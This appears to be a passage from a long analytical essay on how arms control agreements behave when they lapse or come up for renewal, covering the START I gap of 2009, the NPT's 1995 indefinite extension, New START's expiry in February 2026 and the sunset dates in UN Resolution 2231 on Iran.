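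The limits on the weapons had also lapsed. A 2002 treaty was still in force, but its warhead ceiling would not apply until the end of 2012 and it had no inspections of its own. For the time being, as the nuclear analyst Joshua Pollack said in The Christian Science Monitor's *DOES resume monitoring of both sides nuclear forces*, neither arsenal was under "any binding limits". Even so, both sides' forces stayed at roughly the same levels.

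The two presidents signed the replacement, New START, on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The negotiators had overrun START I's expiry by only four months. Ratification took the other ten months of the gap, and during that time both countries had at least a signatory's weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Inspections and data exchanges resumed under New START, but American monitoring of the Votkinsk missile plant did not. Russia only had to give notice within 48 hours when a missile left the plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It is unclear how much START's lapse contributed to this change. The Washington Times reported that Obama's officials told Congress they were "stuck" with a concession from November 2008, though Democrats and Republicans disputed who had conceded what. Russia firmly opposed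 monitoring at its plants and might have kept it out of any new treaty. But if the parties had extended START, American inspectors would have stayed at the plant while the two sides argued. Once the treaty had ended, Washington would have had to bargain to get them back.

### Why neither side broke out

In 1977 and 2009 both governments expected a new treaty soon, and an obvious build-up would have put it at risk. The 50-missile difference between Carter's figure and Gromyko's mattered far less to either side than the treaty. Talks alone were not enough to preserve the limits, since Reagan dropped them in May 1986 while American and Soviet negotiators were still meeting regularly in Geneva.

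It also helped that each side could watch the other by satellite. Silos are large and do not move, and submarines are built in known shipyards, so neither government had to take the other's word about launchers. Satellites were less useful for determining what was inside a silo. In September 1977 the Americans worried that they could not tell which launchers in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, held missiles with multiple warheads. Gromyko called the problem artificial but agreed to count every launcher there as holding such a missile, so a satellite photograph was enough for the count. No such rule could make up for the loss of the inspectors at Votkinsk, because a satellite can miss a mobile missile altogether.

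A new silo field or submarine takes years to build, so if one side had started, the other would have seen it and could have begun its own before the balance changed much. A gap of fourteen months is short for forces like these, though it would be long in AI training. Slow construction makes it less dangerous to trust a promise, but it does not ensure that the promise is kept, as the battleships of the 1930s show.

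Finally, the limits required fairly little of either country. START's ceilings were well above what either had in 2009. The SALT agreements counted launchers and left both sides free to put more warheads on each. Reagan (1986), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, complained that SALT had codified a build-up, with Soviet strategic warheads and bombs quadrupling since 1972. He had just abandoned the limits and had good reason to criticize them, but his point is fair. SALT II did force both countries to retire some older weapons as new ones arrived. Nobody knows whether they would have kept an unratified promise that required deep cuts.

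### What a promise could not supply

Governments can make political commitments quickly. Vance needed only one announcement, and in 2009 the presidents agreed on a statement within hours of the deadline, which had left too little time for a binding version. But these commitments created no binding obligation, so neither side could claim a breach or was entitled to notice if the other changed its mind.

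They also got no new information. The best evidence of the harm this can do comes from 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons and dismantle many of them, without a treaty or inspections. Bunn and Rhinelander regard this as a great achievement, and the withdrawals did happen. Yet six years later the United States did not know how many of the withdrawn Soviet warheads Russia had dismantled and how many it had stored. A Pentagon official estimated that Russia had about ten times as many short-range nuclear weapons as the United States.

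A political commitment can include inspections if both sides want them. Bunn and Rhinelander cite the Stockholm Accord of 1986, which limited military manoeuvres in Europe. Reagan insisted that it be only a political obligation, but it provided for on-site inspections. AFP reported that in 2009 the United States pressed Russia to let START inspections continue after the treaty ended, and that Russia refused.

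## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a 25-year term made permanent in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has two kinds of members. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass nuclear weapons on to anyone else. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article VI obliges both groups to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty took effect in March 1970, but its text left open how long it would last beyond 25 years. In May 1995 its members made it permanent without a vote, and it stayed in force throughout.

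### A decision date instead of an end date

Article X(2) required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not end the treaty immediately. But Graham pointed out in *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that a majority could still set an end date by choosing a single fixed extension. Even a one-week extension would have met the wording of the article, though not its spirit.

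No state had a veto over the extension. The treaty had just under 180 parties in 1995, so 90 votes were enough. Staying away had the same effect as voting against, because the article required a majority of all parties. But a few unwilling governments could not end the treaty by doing nothing, whereas either party to START I could end that treaty this way. The decision also needed no ratification. An amendment would have been much harder, because it needed a majority that included every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board of governors, followed by ratification.

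Article X(2) did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to decide. Graham, then the chief lawyer of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in 1989 that the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. On that reading, the article worked much like a continuation clause. Egypt had accepted the wording in 1968 only on the understanding that it could not end the treaty after 25 years. But Graham's government wanted a permanent treaty, and others read the text differently. In 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and a Nigerian delegate told the United Nations that the NPT would expire in 1995. Nobody ever had to settle the question, but until 1995 the doubt helped countries that wanted concessions.

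### Why the treaty had a term at all

The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the treaty, wanted unlimited duration. Italy was one of the first to object, and in July 1967 it suggested that parties should be free to leave after the first review conference, five years in. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967), the Americans replied that the treaty would ban making weapons but not preparing to make them, for example by stockpiling plutonium. If the treaty might end soon, each country would prepare in case the others built weapons. The Italian diplomat at the meeting said he finally understood this "eight months pregnant" argument. The Americans also expected a "considerable lapse" before anyone could conclude a new treaty, by which time it might be too late to stop more countries from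 getting the bomb.

Italy tried again in October, proposing a fixed term that would renew automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967), the Italian delegate warned against locking future generations into an "iron corset" that might burst. West Germany also opposed unlimited duration. Switzerland wanted a definite term followed by a conference on renewal, partly because nuclear science was developing so unpredictably. It added that countries without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Graham thinks the objectors wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons if the world changed, without having to declare that their "supreme interests" were at risk, as the treaty's withdrawal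 clause required.

In January 1968 the American and Soviet negotiators proposed the text that became Article X(2). It provided for the conference Switzerland wanted, but not the easy exit Italy wanted. Instead of letting each country decide for itself at the end of every term, as Italy had proposed, it let a majority decide for everyone. A country that disliked the result could leave only through the withdrawal clause.

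### The bargain of 1995

As the date approached, the United States, Russia and their allies wanted to make the treaty permanent. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, preferred renewable 25-year periods but could not agree on how to renew them. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) explains that under a "green light" design the treaty would renew automatically unless a majority blocked it, while a "red light" design required a majority to approve each new period.

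The nuclear powers began making concessions shortly before the conference opened on 17 April. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Britain announced on 4 April that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Two days later, Britain and France dropped their demand that a planned nuclear test ban exempt safety tests. On 11 April the UN Security Council updated its assurances to countries without nuclear weapons. The timing of these concessions is the best evidence that the date gave countries without nuclear weapons leverage.

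The compromise came largely from South Africa, which had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. Du Preez, who worked on the NPT in South Africa's foreign ministry, describes a meeting in Pretoria at the start of April. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, favoured a limited extension, but the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, thought the treaty too important to put at risk. Mbeki proposed that South Africa support permanence together with a set of principles that would carry moral weight, and du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen had to draft them overnight. Bill Clinton had written to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for his support, but du Preez sees no evidence that American pressure decided the matter.

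The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked South Africa to draft the statement of principles and had about 25 delegations negotiate over it. The statement went through 11 versions. According to the Acronym Institute, Germany did much to develop the second part of the package, a stronger review process.

Canada, meanwhile, was collecting signatures for permanence. It had 103 when the deadline for proposals passed and eventually reached 111, well over the 90 it needed. A member of its delegation recalls in InDepthNews' *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that he kept the signed declarations in a briefcase under his seat as insurance. It is less clear how firm this majority was. Rauf and Johnson (1995) counted some 80 countries that backed indefinite extension "in one way or another" in the opening debate, and 10 that opposed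 it. Du Preez cites a survey by two advocacy groups that found only 63 to 73 countries favoured unconditional permanence. He believes that many non-aligned signatories had no instructions from home and would have voted the other way.

The conference extended the treaty without a vote. South Africa had argued that a narrow victory would weaken it, and most delegations wanted to avoid one. On 11 May, as the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows, Dhanapala told the delegates that a majority for extension clearly existed and asked whether anyone objected to adopting the package, and nobody did. Agreeing was easier because the decision extended the treaty on the ground that "a majority exists", which a government could accept as a fact without supporting permanence. Egypt, Syria, Nigeria and Malaysia put their disagreement on record in the speeches afterwards, and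 Malaysia's delegate said that a secret ballot would have produced a different result.

### What the non-nuclear states received

Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the disarmament programme in "Principles and Objectives", a decision that accompanied the extension. Negotiators were to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by September 1996, the programme's only deadline, and to start work on another banning the production of nuclear material for weapons. The nuclear powers also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut their arsenals.

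A separate decision strengthened the treaty's reviews. The parties would still hold a review conference every five years, but a preparatory committee would now meet in each of the three years before it and discuss substance as well as procedure. Canada's delegate, Christopher Westdal, compared this schedule to going to the dentist four years out of five, and described the whole package as "permanence with accountability".

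The last part was a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Kimball and Rydell believe the conference could not have avoided a vote without this resolution. Arab governments objected to binding themselves forever while Israel, which had nuclear facilities outside international inspection, stayed out of the treaty. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored the resolution. It did not go as far as the Arab states wanted, and Jordan's delegate regretted that it did not clearly call on Israel to join.

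### Did they give up their leverage?

Critics raised this complaint within minutes of the decision. Nigeria's delegate said that permanence removed the urge to negotiate quickly on disarmament, and Malaysia's called it "a carte blanche to the nuclear-weapon States". The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, had lobbied for periodic extensions conditional on clear progress towards disarmament. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST, an oral history project, remembers perhaps 15 to 20 governments pushing for a shorter extension, such as ten years followed by another vote, to keep up the pressure.

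The exchange was also legally unequal, because the non-nuclear states made a binding obligation permanent and received mostly political commitments in return. Iran's delegate described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension", but Graham had already concluded that the conference could not attach new conditions without amending the treaty. The treaty would remain permanent even if the nuclear powers broke their promises.

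Defenders of permanence answer that an end to the treaty would have hurt the non-nuclear states most. The five nuclear powers would have kept their weapons, while other states would have had to wonder whether their neighbours were seeking them. This makes it hard to believe any threat by the non-nuclear states to let the treaty lapse. Doubt about the treaty's future might also have weakened restraint well before any end date, for the reason the Americans gave Italy in 1967. One expert in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* credits permanence with providing a "long-term reliable basis" for non-proliferation. Nobody can say how much preparation for a lapse permanence prevented, since the treaty never came close enough to ending.

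Malaysia's delegate answered that rolling 25-year periods would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while giving the parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers' record. Whether this would have worked depends on how the periods were renewed. If renewal were automatic unless a majority voted to end the treaty, the treaty would have been almost as secure as a permanent one, but the nuclear powers would have had little reason to fear such a vote. If each new period needed approval, the threat would have been more serious, but everyone would also have had more reason to prepare for a failed vote. A renewal vote that worried the nuclear powers would probably also have unsettled the countries that relied on the treaty.

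### The review conferences since 1995

The nuclear powers kept making promises after the treaty became permanent, which suggests that permanence did not remove all pressure on them. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time in 1996. The 2000 review conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and the 2010 conference agreed on 22 actions. But the test ban has never entered into force, the treaty on nuclear material has never been concluded, and du Preez describes the key agreements of those years as "long forgotten, if not shredded".

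Four of the six review conferences since 1995 failed to agree on a substantive outcome, first in 2005 and then three times in a row, in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Before 1995, two of the four conferences, those of 1980 and 1990, ended without a final declaration. The record since 1995 looks worse, but the comparison is weak with so few cases. The earlier failures do show that conferences could fail while the nuclear powers still had to win an extension of the treaty.

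The immediate causes of the last three review conference failures had little to do with the treaty's duration. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, the subject of the 1995 resolution. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. The 2026 conference, held less than three months after New START expired, broke down mainly over Iran. The United States insisted that the final document name Iran as a country that could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

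The drafting at the 2026 review conference supports the critics more than the failure to reach consensus does. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages cut between the first and last drafts, including criticism of countries that were expanding or modernising their arsenals. The drafters also dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states kept the passage supporting the test ban despite American objections. NTI sees the repeated failures as a symptom of a bargain that looks increasingly one-sided.

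The size of the arsenals gives the critics less support. Malaysia's delegate said in 1995 that the two largest nuclear powers had 38,700 warheads between them in 1970 and 40,000 in 1995. On those figures, the prospect of an extension decision had not brought their arsenals below the 1970 level. The arsenals have shrunk by well over half since the treaty became permanent, mainly because the Cold War had ended. Neither trend had much to do with Article X(2). The concessions that do seem to have resulted from it came in the last weeks before the conference, which suggests that a date 25 years away exerts little pressure for most of that time.

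Ten-year extensions would have brought votes in 2005, 2015 and 2025, close to three of the failed conferences. The treaty might well have survived those votes. Review conferences work by consensus, so one or two governments can block a final document. An extension under the rule in Article X(2) would now need the support of 96 of the 191 parties, and no single government could veto it. The nuclear powers would have had to win those votes, and could not have stripped the draft text so freely in 2026 if they had needed the same delegations to support an extension. But every non-nuclear state would also have had to plan for the possibility that a vote would fail. Because the treaty is permanent, the failure in 2026 changed no one's legal obligations, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

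## New START: the expiry of February 2026

New START was the last treaty capping the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and ten months later the two governments had not begun to negotiate one. The treaty had originally been due to expire five years earlier, but the two governments extended it two days before the deadline.

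### What the treaty required

The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the 800 limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of spare launchers that it could quickly fill.

The treaty counted the warheads mounted on missiles, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. A country could therefore respect the limit and still have more than 1,550 weapons ready. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) puts the real maximum for the United States at about 2,200.

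Satellites are little help in counting the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so New START relied on inspectors. The treaty (text at NTI) let each side inspect missile, submarine and air bases and check the declared number of warheads there. Inspectors could also visit other sites to confirm that the other side had destroyed or converted weapons as it claimed. The two countries kept a shared database of their forces, notified each other of changes, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

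### A single extension

Article XIV set a ten-year term from February 2011 and allowed the two governments to agree to extend it by up to five years. Both treated this as a one-time option.

After the two presidents had used the treaty's extension option, they could no longer keep the limits binding by themselves. An amendment could have set a later end date, but Article XV required it to be ratified in the same way as the treaty itself, which in the United States means with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A new treaty would have needed the same. Without an amendment or a new treaty, the presidents could only make a political commitment.

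The first deadline came in February 2021. Donald Trump's administration had held few constructive talks with Russia in its first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and had failed in 2020 to bring China into negotiations. In its last months it proposed a short extension, on condition that Russia accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years. NTI's *New START Treaty* dates the extension to 3 February.

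The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 on its existing terms. Trump's negotiators had tried to use the deadline to win concessions and got none. The treaty survived because a new president wanted its limits more than he wanted the concessions, and because he could keep them through a binding extension that took only two weeks.

### The inspectors leave first

American inspectors last visited a Russian base under the treaty in March 2020. The Covid pandemic stopped the visits, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks would have to include Britain and France.

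Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that by the end of March Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. The United States withheld its own data in response. It considered Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid, so in its view the treaty still bound Russia. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits.

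Russia seems mostly to have stayed within the treaty's limits after the suspension. The Federation of American Scientists quotes State Department reports that found no "large-scale activity" above them. The report for 2024 added that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. Even without inspectors, American intelligence could detect a possible small excess, but it could not establish whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

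Schneider, who once represented the Pentagon in arms control talks, thinks Russia has probably used the years without inspections to load many more warheads in secret. He gives no direct evidence, and the State Department's findings weigh against his view. But he can cite New START's chief negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, who explained in 2020 that her team had dropped older counting rules because inspectors would confirm the declared numbers. The warhead limit therefore lost its main check when inspections stopped, almost six years before the limit expired.

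### An offer without an answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin told his Security Council that Russia was prepared to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after the expiry date. The Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025) records his condition that the United States act "in a similar spirit" and avoid steps that would upset the existing balance. He said American plans for missile defence, especially interceptors in space, could nullify the arrangement. Russia would decide after that year whether to continue.

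Putin did not mention inspections or data exchanges. Liang (2025) points out in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that he also did not ask for an agreement or even an American announcement, which meant Russia could begin its restraint alone.

The White House press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good", and Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. Two days after the offer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio met the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, but they announced no progress on arms control. In January 2026 Trump told The New York Times that China should be part of a new treaty but that he would make a deal with Russia without it. By 4 February the administration's position had hardened. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Rubio as saying that true arms control was impossible without China. The same day,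 the Russian foreign ministry confirmed it had received no formal reply to the offer.

Trump would have found support in Washington for refusing the offer, judging by the title of Salem's report on a Senate hearing that week, *Senate panel witnesses oppose New START extension* (2026). Gottemoeller warned the same committee that if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

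The treaty expired the next day. Trump posted that it was a badly negotiated deal which Russia was violating, and that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. In both 2021 and 2026, Russia was willing to keep the treaty's numerical limits, and the outcome depended on the United States. Biden agreed to a binding extension in 2021, but by 2026 only an exchange of promises was available, and Trump did not accept it.

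### From Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen

New START's expiry in February 2026 left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that this was the first time since 1972, but there were also gaps that began in 1977 and 2009. Washington and Moscow were already working on a new treaty when those gaps began, whereas in 2026 they were not negotiating one.

For a day it looked as though the United States and Russia might agree on a stopgap. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had discussed the treaty with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. One source said that both sides would observe the limits for at least six months while they negotiated. Another source confirmed the discussions but not an agreement, and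 neither president had approved anything.

The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, acknowledged the next day that the negotiators had discussed starting arms control talks soon. But he told reporters that any extension would have to be formal and that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Fortune, 2026). This objection was odd because his president had proposed an informal arrangement in September. Insisting on a formal extension also left little to agree on, because that was no longer possible without ratification.

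After the treaty expired, only a Russian promise remained. On 11 February Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. According to The Republic, he saw reason to believe that Washington was "in no hurry to abandon these limits" and promised to work actively on a new agreement if that proved true. The United States did not make a matching promise, though it had in 1977.

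Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, set out Washington's terms in a speech in Geneva on 6 February, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He wanted the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range or "tactical" ones that New START had left out, and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied the same day that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Shen also urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer.

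China has more than 600 warheads and wants the United States and Russia, which are each believed to have more than 5,000, to reduce their arsenals first. New START's expiry date gave China no reason to change this position. China was not a party to the treaty, so when it lapsed, China lost no benefit that it could recover by negotiating.

In August, six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue in the current circumstances. In late September, Peskov said that arms control talks should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

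A few signs of progress on arms control appeared before the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, China, in November. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals. On 16 November, the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

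Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that their declaration repeated the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It gave no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations to cut arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. In the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, said the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

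His later assessment, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), was harsher. The three countries had endorsed the same formula with Britain and France in 2022, and that time had also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

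At a forum in Doha on 5 December, Lavrov doubted that returning to lapsed agreements such as New START would be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). He wanted a fresh assessment that included France's plan to offer nuclear deterrence to other European countries. He said Russia respected China's refusal to negotiate and had no military alliance with China, whereas Britain and France were American allies whose arsenals Russia could not ignore. Ten months after the lapse, each side wanted the other's partners to take part, so a negotiation between two countries might now need five.

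### Have the arsenals grown?

There is no public evidence that either country has exceeded the old limits since the expiry. In late October, Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration "would be right to upload warheads" (put more of them on existing missiles), which suggests that it had not yet visibly done so. In December, Kimball was still urging the nuclear powers to promise not to upload more. Without inspections or data exchanges, though, a modest increase could stay hidden for some time.

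The United States has taken at least one preparatory step. To comply with New START, the navy had converted four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines so that they could not launch nuclear missiles. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them after 1 March 2026. That date was less than four weeks after the treaty's last day, and Congress chose it two months before Putin made his offer, so legislators evidently thought the limits would probably be gone by then. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to meet opposition inside the government and to take several months, if not years.

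DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States could also expand its current forces and field new shorter-range nuclear weapons if the president ordered it. In September the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported Pentagon plans for more such weapons. New START would not have prevented them, since it never covered tactical weapons.

The United States and Russia kept many of the warheads they removed from their missiles, so neither would have to build new ones to exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each country could add to its existing forces.

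| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 more | about 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more, or 800–900 in theory | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons available | hundreds of weapons |

Loading every missile and bomber to capacity would nearly double both deployed arsenals, but the federation considers this highly unlikely. Submarines would have to return to port one after another over many months, and fully loaded missiles would leave commanders with fewer options. Bombers are the fastest to arm. Hundreds of American weapons are already stored at bomber bases, and crews could load them within days or weeks.

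Money would not be much of an obstacle either. Schneider cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that raising American deployed forces to 3,500 warheads would cost only $100 million. Unlike the battleships of the 1930s, the extra warheads already existed when the limits lapsed, so a short gap in the limits could matter much more.

Experts disagree about who would win such a race. One published estimate, cited in Schneider's article, is that the United States could deploy 3,570 warheads and Russia 2,475. Schneider thinks the Russian figure is far too low and that an American increase would only close a gap. Gottemoeller's warning to the Senate also implied that Russia might expand faster. A deadline puts little pressure on either government if both believe they would do well without limits, and this disagreement makes it possible for both to believe that.

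### The American case for letting it end

The Trump administration mainly argued that the treaty restrained the wrong forces. According to DiNanno, New START covered almost all of the nuclear weapons that the United States had deployed, only a fraction of Russia's larger stockpile and none of China's. Russia has thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, while the United States is thought to have about 200. When the Senate approved New START, it asked for a follow-on agreement to deal with this imbalance, but successive administrations failed to get one. Russia had also developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo that the treaty did not limit.

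China had changed the most since 2010. Rubio, in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. The treaty's ceilings were set when the United States had one other large nuclear power to deter, and it might soon have two. DiNanno complained that China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal. He also accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosive test in June 2020.

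Rubio's second argument was that Russia had already ended New START in practice when it stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States would have bound only itself by keeping to the limits. DiNanno saw the 1991 promises on tactical weapons as a warning because, in his account, the United States kept them and Russia did not. Schneider argues that Putin's offer, a promise without inspections, would likewise have let Russia cheat at little risk while the United States complied. He adds that the offer's condition on missile defence would have given Moscow a way to obstruct Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and that Putin could have dragged out any new talks indefinitely.

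The administration proposed multilateral talks and did not present the expiry as the end of arms control. It said it would negotiate from a position of strength. DiNanno suggested that the success of the talks would help determine how much deterrence was enough. On this view, the freedom to build up the US arsenal was also a way to get Russia and China to negotiate.

### The critics' case

Critics mostly objected to giving up the existing limits before a replacement existed. Kimball argues that accepting Putin's offer would have allowed time to work out a new framework. Trump did not accept it, and by December there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

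The Federation of American Scientists is most worried about how each side will plan. Both countries designed their modernization programmes assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Without limits or data, each will tend to assume the worst about the other and build accordingly, which would leave each with hundreds more warheads aimed at it. Larger American and Russian arsenals would also make it harder to persuade China to accept limits. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* predicted that Trump would come under growing pressure from defence contractors and some members of Congress to enlarge the arsenal.

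The federation also answers the complaint about verification. It thinks inspectors are unlikely to return soon, and one of its authors has proposed an agreement that each side would check with satellites and other remote sensors. Both countries would help make launchers and bombers easier to count. This might work well for launchers but would probably be weaker on the number of warheads inside each missile. In any case, the United States could hardly negotiate such a scheme quickly, because it has cut funding for the offices that would do the work.

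The American case against a multi-year renewal of the treaty is stronger than the case against the one-year offer. A promise to observe the limits would not have stopped Washington from pressing China or raising the subject of tactical weapons, and Trump could have dropped it at any time, as Reagan dropped SALT II in 1986. The United States does not appear to have exceeded 1,550 warheads in the ten months that followed, so accepting the offer would probably not have required it to give up any warheads so far. It might have had to hold back some preparations, if Russia had treated Golden Dome or the reopened submarine tubes as a reason to walk away.

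The critics may be too hopeful about what an extra year would have achieved. Two days before the treaty expired, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, was still demanding "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia before any dialogue on strategic weapons.

### Why 2026 differed from 2021

The war in Ukraine largely explains why no successor to New START was ready in February 2026 and why inspections had ended long before. Russia suspended the treaty over American support for Ukraine and for years refused to discuss arms control separately from the rest of its relationship with the United States. Trump had also said that talks might have to wait until the war was over.

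The bad relationship is a weaker explanation for why Washington did not answer a Russian offer. By then the two governments were in regular contact and their envoys were discussing the treaty. In Shenzhen, Trump called Putin "my friend" but left without arms talks. If hostility had been the main obstacle, the leaders' warmer relations should have produced more progress.

The American silence fits better with a wish to be free to build more weapons. DiNanno said that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible, and he called the expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint". Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, gave much the same explanation in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), though he had an interest in blaming Washington. However, the United States has made little visible use of its freedom, and Trump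 has often said that he wants fewer nuclear weapons. His administration seems to have wanted the option of a larger force, mainly because of China, more than an immediate buildup. The United States therefore did not expect to lose much when the limits ended, so the deadline put no effective pressure on it.

The clause itself mattered less. It allowed only one extension, so Trump could not repeat Biden's quick and binding solution, but DiNanno's speech makes it fairly clear that he did not want to. The fixed end date did make leaving easy. If New START had continued until one side gave notice, Trump would have had to name the "extraordinary events" that justified withdrawal and then wait three months. He might well have done so, since he had pulled the United States out of two other arms control treaties in his first term, but he could not have ended New START simply by failing to reply.

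## Security Council measures with end dates: Iran, Syria and North Korea

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Any permanent member can therefore use its veto to end a measure that needs a new resolution to continue, or to preserve one that continues until a resolution ends it. The Council used both designs in a single 2015 resolution on Iran.

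### The timetable of the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The main restrictions were on enrichment, which uses centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5 percent, and weapons need about 90. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and replaced the older UN sanctions with narrower restrictions that would end in stages. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* and The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* list the main dates.

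| Date | What ended or was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN arms embargo |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles and missile technology |
| 18 October 2025 | Resolution 2231 itself, including the power to restore the old sanctions |
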